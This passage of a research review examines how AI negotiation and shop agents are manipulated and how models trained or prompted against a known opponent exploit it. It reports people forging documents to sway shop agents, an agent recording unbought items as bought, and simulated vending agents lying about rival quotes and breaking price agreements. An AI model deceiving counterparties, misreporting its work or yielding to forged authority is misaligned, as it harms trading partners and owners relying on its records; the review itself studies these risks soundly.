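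The newer agents had therefore identified the forgery and still acted on it. Zhu and colleagues' buyers exceeded the budgets in their instructions, which looks like a similar gap between the information a model has and how it acts. This gap also limits how much a second agent can help. The supervisor got its information about the board from the shopkeeper, ran on similar technology and had no independent way to check.

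The journalists had already spent a week on the older version when they tried the newer one, so we can't tell whether Sonnet 4.5 would have held out against people new to it. The results are also hard to generalise because there were few sites, mostly at AI companies, where staff know more about language models than most shoppers do. Customers treated the shops as a game, and Andon Labs accepts that the constant attacks make its sites less realistic. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, told the newspaper that the shop's model had fewer safeguards than the ones Claude's ordinary users get. However, someone stealing for money might have been more persistent than a reporter who wanted free snacks.

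### Later agents, in an office and in simulation

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a shorter test at Fortune magazine. About 25 editors and reporters dealt with Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected the letter, and also refused to buy firearms or marijuana. But it couldn't keep up with dozens of simultaneous requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

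Rejecting the letter was an improvement on what happened in the newsroom, where forged papers eventually worked. But the editor was asking for something improper, and even Sonnet 3.7 usually refused such requests. Lichtenberg doesn't describe anyone haggling over prices or persisting for weeks, and he doesn't name Vendo's base model.

Andon Labs also runs simulated shops, which it can repeat under the same rules. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year and faces hostile suppliers, among other problems. Some recent models have themselves exploited others in this test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to become a rival's wholesaler so that it could control the rival's prices. The post describes similar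 behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less misconduct than in those earlier models but weaker business results. The models differ in too many ways to say whether honesty cost Opus 4.8 money.

A buyer can invent a lower quote from a rival without first practicing against a particular supplier. This works on any supplier that can't check the claim and would rather cut its price than lose the order.

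In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 compete in a simulated vending business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Suppose two machines agree to charge $3 for a drink that costs them $1. If each sells 50 a day, each makes $100. If one then cuts its price to $2.90 and takes all 100 buyers, it makes $190 a day and the other makes nothing until it responds. Opus 5 also broke agreements with rivals and invented supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

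Vending Times gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182, but TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, attributes that figure to a separate test in which Opus 5 ran a shop without competitors. TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. GPT-5.6 Sol may have won for reasons other than the broken agreement. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which models they were, so they could learn about a particular rival only by dealing with it during the simulated year.

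## What does practising against one known model gain, and does the gain carry over?

People who dealt with Anthropic's shops learned which tactics worked by trying them on the live agent. Someone who knows an agent's base model can do the same in private, as often as they like, before the real negotiation. In the most thorough test of this, a trained buyer earned almost twice as much as the best untrained buyer from the seller it had practised on, and it kept about 60% of that lead against a seller it had not practised on. In another experiment practice added nothing, and in a third it helped against only one of two new opponents.

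### Practising by changing the instructions

A negotiator can practise against a model without training anything, by improving its agent's instructions after each attempt, as Pungas did by hand before the MIT competition. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) automated this with two models haggling over the price of a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each game, another copy of one player's model read that player's conversations and gave it three suggestions. That player then started again with the old conversations and the suggestions in its prompt. Its rival always ran on GPT-3.5 and had no record of earlier games.

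For comparison, the researchers also wrote ten suggestions and gave sellers three of them, picked at random. The table shows the average price over 500 games.

| Seller | Before any advice | After the critic's advice | After random advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $17.03 | $16.83 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $15.98 | $16.33 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.98 | $16.89 |

Random advice worked about as well as advice from a critic that had read the games. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary bargaining advice, and little from anything the critic noticed about GPT-3.5 as a buyer. (The researchers may have had GPT-3.5's habits in mind when they wrote their list, though.)

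In Fu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 cut the average price they paid as buyers by $3.00 and $1.20 after one round of advice, while the two weaker models cut it by $0.50 or less. Over five successive games, GPT-4 kept getting better prices as both buyer and seller, but more of its negotiations failed. The main measure was the average price of completed deals, which leaves out the failures and so makes the practice look more valuable than it was. The rival was always GPT-3.5, so the results can't show whether the lessons would have helped against another model.

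### Emotions chosen for one seller

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for tactics. Before each message, the program assigned the buyer one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or happiness, using a set of probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The researchers started with 10 to 50 random sets and had the buyer negotiate using each. They kept the sets that won large savings in few rounds, then combined and altered them to make new ones. The sellers ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the goods came from 20 Craigslist listings.

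In one test, the average saving rose from 11.4% after one round of this selection to 41.7% after five, and another five rounds brought no improvement. In all nine pairings of buyer and seller models, the resulting buyers saved more than either buyers with no emotional instructions or buyers with one fixed emotion.

Results for buyers with a fixed emotion hint that gains may not carry over from one seller model to another. GPT-5-mini sellers conceded more to angry or disgusted buyers but held firm against sad or fearful ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers were more susceptible to sadness and fear, and Gemini-2.5-Pro hardly responded to any fixed negative emotion. A buyer that had learned to be angry with GPT-5-mini might therefore gain little from DeepSeek-V3.1. But Long and colleagues tested each set of probabilities only on the seller it had evolved against. In the earlier notation, they measured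 the total gain, V(sA, A) − V(s0, A), but did not test sA on a second model B.

Their paper also says that sellers learned manipulative tactics through this process, such as threatening to raise the price after five more rounds. But the experiment optimised only the buyers, while the sellers kept their ordinary instructions, so if the sellers did make such threats, they probably did so without any practice.

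Practice can also give an agent information it won't have in real use. Someone who practises on a rented model sets both sides' limits, so they could end up with instructions that work only if the buyer knows the seller's cost. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) avoids this when it automatically tunes a GPT-5 negotiator's instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 proposes the changes, and it sees only what the negotiator would see in real use, such as the negotiator's own limit and the offers so far.

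### Training a buyer against a fixed seller

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of its instructions. The model negotiates many times, software scores each result, and training makes the replies that led to high scores more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer this way on Qwen3-30B, Alibaba's open 30-billion-parameter model. The seller ran on a copy of the original model, which stayed unchanged throughout. The buyer practised on 802 products from the AmazonHistoryPrice dataset, and the researchers kept another 128 for testing. Each side could send at most six messages.

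If the two sides agreed, the buyer scored its share of the surplus, (budget − price) / |budget − cost|. It scored 0 if the talks failed and −1 if it bid over its budget. For some products the cost was above the budget, so any deal would break the budget, and the buyer could do no better than leave with a score of 0.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same negotiation. Suppose the buyer tries to buy one product eight times. Four attempts score 0.2, two score 0.8, one ends without a deal and one ends with a bid over budget. The average is 0.175. GRPO strongly reinforces the replies in the two best attempts, barely changes those in the attempts that scored 0.2, slightly discourages those in the attempt without a deal and discourages those in the overbid attempt most. Comparing attempts at the same product prevents the buyer from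 getting credit just because a product is easy.

Each training step used 64 products with eight attempts at each, or 512 negotiations. After 60 steps, the buyer had negotiated about 30,700 times, twice as many as all the models combined in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament.

### From low offers to good prices

Before training, the buyer usually opened close to its budget. During the first 12 steps, it learned to open much lower and got better prices. Between steps 12 and 20, its opening offers were at their lowest, talks ran long, and the seller often refused to deal. The score stopped rising because a few excellent deals no longer made up for the failed negotiations.

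By step 30, the buyer had raised its opening offers slightly and was closing more deals. Between steps 30 and 60, it lowered its opening offers again, but this time it kept reaching agreement in about 90% of the negotiations where a deal was possible. On the test products, its rate of over-budget bids fell from 10.35% before training to 0.10% after.

Liu, Chen and colleagues illustrate the change with a negotiation over a bottle of cologne listed at $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer offered $50, the seller asked for $60, and the buyer then offered $56, saying this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer got none of the surplus. The trained buyer opened at $10. The seller said it couldn't go below $30, and after one more exchange the buyer offered $30 and falsely claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer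 got 79% of the surplus.

Much of the difference arose before any real argument. The seller's first counter was $60 after an opening offer of $50, but $30 after an opening offer of $10, for the same product at the same cost. This is anchoring, which a buyer can try without practising against Qwen3-30B, though practice may have taught the buyer how far it could push this particular seller.

The researchers attribute the last stage of learning to the buyer becoming more persuasive, because its conversations grew longer while its deal rate held steady. The buyer may instead have learned which sequence of prices the seller would accept, regardless of the wording. Replaying the trained buyer's offers with neutral wording would help distinguish the two explanations.

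### Two ways to calculate the carry-over

After training, Liu, Chen and colleagues tested the buyer on the 128 unused products, first against the Qwen3-30B seller and then against GPT-5.4, which it had never faced. They also tested several untuned models as buyers.

| Buyer | Score against the Qwen3-30B seller | Score against the GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.766 | 0.408 |
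| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.013 | −0.274 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 0.182 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 0.106 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0.324 | 0.122 |

Compared with the untrained buyer, the trained buyer gained 0.75 against the seller it had practised with and about 0.68 against a different seller, so by this measure roughly 90% of the gain carried over.

The other way to measure the carry-over is to compare the tuned buyer with GPT-5.4, the best untuned buyer. The tuned buyer led by 0.364 (0.766 − 0.402) against the Qwen3-30B seller and by 0.226 (0.408 − 0.182) against the GPT-5.4 seller, so only about 62% of its lead carried over.

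The first percentage is higher because the untrained buyer did so badly against GPT-5.4. It bid over its budget in 32% of those negotiations, compared with 10% against the Qwen3-30B seller, and each overbid lost it a full point. If overbids counted as zero, training would have raised its score by about 0.65 against Qwen3-30B and 0.36 against GPT-5.4, so only 55% of the gain would have carried over. Much of the apparent carry-over therefore comes from the buyer learning to stay within its budget.

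The 62% figure is more useful to someone who wants to exploit an agent and could rent GPT-5.4 instead of training a buyer. However, it mixes the effect of practice with the difference between the two buyers' base models, because nobody trained GPT-5.4 in the same way.

Neither percentage shows how much of the advantage depended on knowing the seller, because GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for every buyer in the table, which left less to win. The ratio of the trained buyer's score to the GPT-5.4 buyer's score rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

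The deal rate is a better clue. The trained buyer closed 92% of its negotiations with the Qwen3-30B seller but only 75% with GPT-5.4. It had learned how low it could go before the Qwen seller gave up, and it was probably too aggressive for GPT-5.4. If a buyer trained on GPT-5.4 got the same share per deal and closed 92% of its negotiations, it would score about 0.50, a model-specific gain of 0.09. This is a guess, since no one trained such a buyer.

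### A figure that appears twice

Liu, Chen and colleagues report 0.408 as both the trained buyer's score and its surplus share against the GPT-5.4 seller. By their definitions, the score counts failed talks as zero and the share leaves them out, so the two can't be equal when a quarter of the talks failed.

The share column may have counted failures as zero too. Other rows support this. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning turned off has a listed share of 0.161 and overbid in 1.6% of its negotiations. Subtracting the penalty for those overbids gives 0.145, close to the listed score of 0.146. If so, the trained buyer's score of 0.408 is correct, and it took about 54% of the surplus in the deals it closed.

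If 0.408 is instead a true share of completed deals, the score should be about 0.31, and the GPT-5.4 buyer's about 0.17. The trained buyer would then have kept 77% of its gain over its untrained self but only 38% of its lead over GPT-5.4. The pattern in the other rows makes this reading less likely, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

### What the seller's rules left out

During training, software checked the seller's replies and stepped in whenever the seller was about to sell below cost, so that the buyer would learn to bargain and not rely on the seller's mistakes. A real exploiter would have no reason to avoid these mistakes, which can be worth a good deal. GPT-4.1 sold below cost in 11.5% of impossible listings when o3 was the buyer.

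The rule probably lowered the total gain from practice, but it may have raised the proportion that carried over. A buyer that learns to cause arithmetic errors in one model may not be able to cause them in another.

Liu, Chen and colleagues also changed the seller's instructions while keeping its model the same. This is closer to what an exploiter would face after practising on the model alone, since owners write their own instructions. One seller begged for better prices, another insulted the buyer, and a third refused almost every offer.

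| Seller's extra instructions | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Beg | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insult | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 or 0.227 |
| Refuse almost every offer | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 or 0.026 |

(The paper's main text and appendix give different scores for GPT-5.4 in two rows.) The trained buyer stayed ahead each time, so its practice was of some use against new instructions. But a single paragraph telling the seller to be stubborn removed most of the buyer's earnings.

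A stubborn seller does better against the trained buyer but much worse against the GPT-5.4 buyer, as the deal rates in the appendix show. Counting failed negotiations as zero, an ordinary seller kept about 0.15 of the surplus against the trained buyer, and a stubborn one kept about 0.27. Against the GPT-5.4 buyer, the ordinary seller kept 0.52 and the stubborn one only 0.03, because the stubborn seller reached a deal in under 7% of its negotiations. The stubborn seller would earn more overall only if more than about four in five customers were trained exploiters.

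### When practice undid what imitation had taught

Bergemann and colleagues trained smaller versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then practised against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random, with the same training method that Liu, Chen and colleagues used. The researchers chose a single fixed opponent because two models that learn together can drift into strange habits that work only on each other. They tested each version against GPT-4.1 and against OpenAI's o3-mini, which it had not met in training. The 8-billion-parameter buyer got these shares of the surplus:

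| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After practising against GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation also made this buyer close more deals. With failed talks counted as zero, its average share rose from 0.12 to 0.28 against GPT-4.1 and from 0.06 to 0.25 against o3-mini. The buyer had practised against neither model and gained about as much against both, so it had evidently learned something general about bargaining. On the cheapest fifth of the items, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, which suggests that it had learned to scale its offers to an item's value.

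Practising against GPT-4.1 then erased the gain. Even against GPT-4.1, the buyer ended up slightly worse than before any training, so there was no advantage to carry over.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the loss-making deals to how they scored the negotiations. A loss-making deal and no deal both scored zero for surplus, so the training gave a seller no reason to prefer walking away. In listings where a deal was possible, closing one usually earned something, so the models learned to close. Against o3-mini, the small seller's rate of loss-making deals in impossible listings fell from 4% to 0.25% after imitation, then rose to 6.5% after practice.

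This explanation fits the 14-billion-parameter seller. Imitation had made it so selective that its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Even if it had taken 68% of the surplus, the most any imitating seller got in any price range, its average would have been about 0.34, below the 0.38 it earned before training. Practice raised the average to about 0.40, so the training achieved what the scoring rewarded and left the seller slightly better off than it had been at the start.

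The small buyer's decline is harder to explain. After imitation, its surplus averaged 0.28 against GPT-4.1. After practice, it took 20.4% of the surplus in the deals it closed, so it could have averaged no more than 0.20 even if every negotiation had ended in a deal. Its share fell even though surplus counted towards its training score. The rest of the score rewarded valid commands and consistent offers, and was worth up to 1.5 points, compared with at most 1 for surplus. The buyer may have gained points there while bargaining less well, or the training may have been unstable.

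Liu, Chen and colleagues gave their buyer a reward of −1 for every overbid, which taught it to respect its budget almost perfectly. This suggests that an explicit penalty would have helped in the other experiment. But their buyer was also larger, always played the same role, and faced a seller that could not sell at a loss, so the two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the penalty alone. Bergemann and colleagues recommend adding such a penalty and training against several opponents instead of one.

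### A gain against one company's models

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers against two buyer models, GPT-5.4-mini in 80% of the training negotiations and GPT-5.5 in the other 20%. The sellers ran on Google's open Gemma 4 models, in four sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, and negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for the contract it got, or −0.3 if the talks failed.

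The researchers tested the sellers against two buyers that the sellers had never negotiated with, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how much better each trained seller did than its untrained version, averaged over the two buyers. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model.

| Size (billions of parameters) | Gain at the lower learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
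|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

The sellers had practised against neither buyer, so these gains all carried over. They seem small compared with those of Liu, Chen and colleagues, but the scales differ, and the untrained Gemma sellers were already competent. The untrained 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.525, about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) in the same role.

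The larger trained sellers also changed how they opened. The untrained ones named specific terms in their first message in at most 26% of negotiations. After training at the higher rate, the 12- and 31-billion-parameter sellers did so in 77% and almost 100%, and usually proposed around 70% of the contract. These openings would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them unchanged, about 0.13 more than the final deals. Opening high and conceding slowly is a common bargaining tactic, which would help explain why it worked on two unfamiliar buyers. Tabacof and Joglekar noticed the change only after seeing the results, and they can't tell whether it caused the gains.

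The researchers trained another 2.3-billion-parameter seller at ten times the lower learning rate. On average it scored 0.050 more than before training, but its score was 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. For the other sellers of that size, that gap was between 0.032 and 0.079.

These figures allow an estimate of how the gain divides between the two buyers. If the untrained seller's gap was d, the gain was 0.050 + (0.175 − d)/2 against GPT-5.6-Terra and 0.050 − (0.175 − d)/2 against Claude Sonnet 5, because both buyers took part in the same number of negotiations. If d was in the range of the other sellers' gaps, the gain was between 0.10 and 0.12 against GPT-5.6-Terra and between −0.02 and 0 against Claude Sonnet 5. In that case, practice against two OpenAI models produced an advantage over a third OpenAI model and practically none over Anthropic's model.

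An exploiter who rehearsed against one of a company's models might therefore keep the advantage when an agent's owner upgrades to the company's next model, and lose it when the owner switches to another company. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one training run. With only one test buyer from each company, it's also unclear whether the seller had learned something about OpenAI's models or just happened to do well against GPT-5.6-Terra. The seller was also malfunctioning somewhat. In 92% of its messages, a fragment of the code for its offer leaked into the text the buyer read, and more than half of its messages began with "I appreciate".

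It is even less certain that the gain carries over to new goods. The sellers trained on eight kinds of business deal, and the researchers held back a ninth, used-car sales. Only two of the eight trained sellers in the table did better on car sales than their untrained versions by more than chance could easily explain. But each seller had only 128 car negotiations, so the test could have missed real gains of the size found elsewhere.
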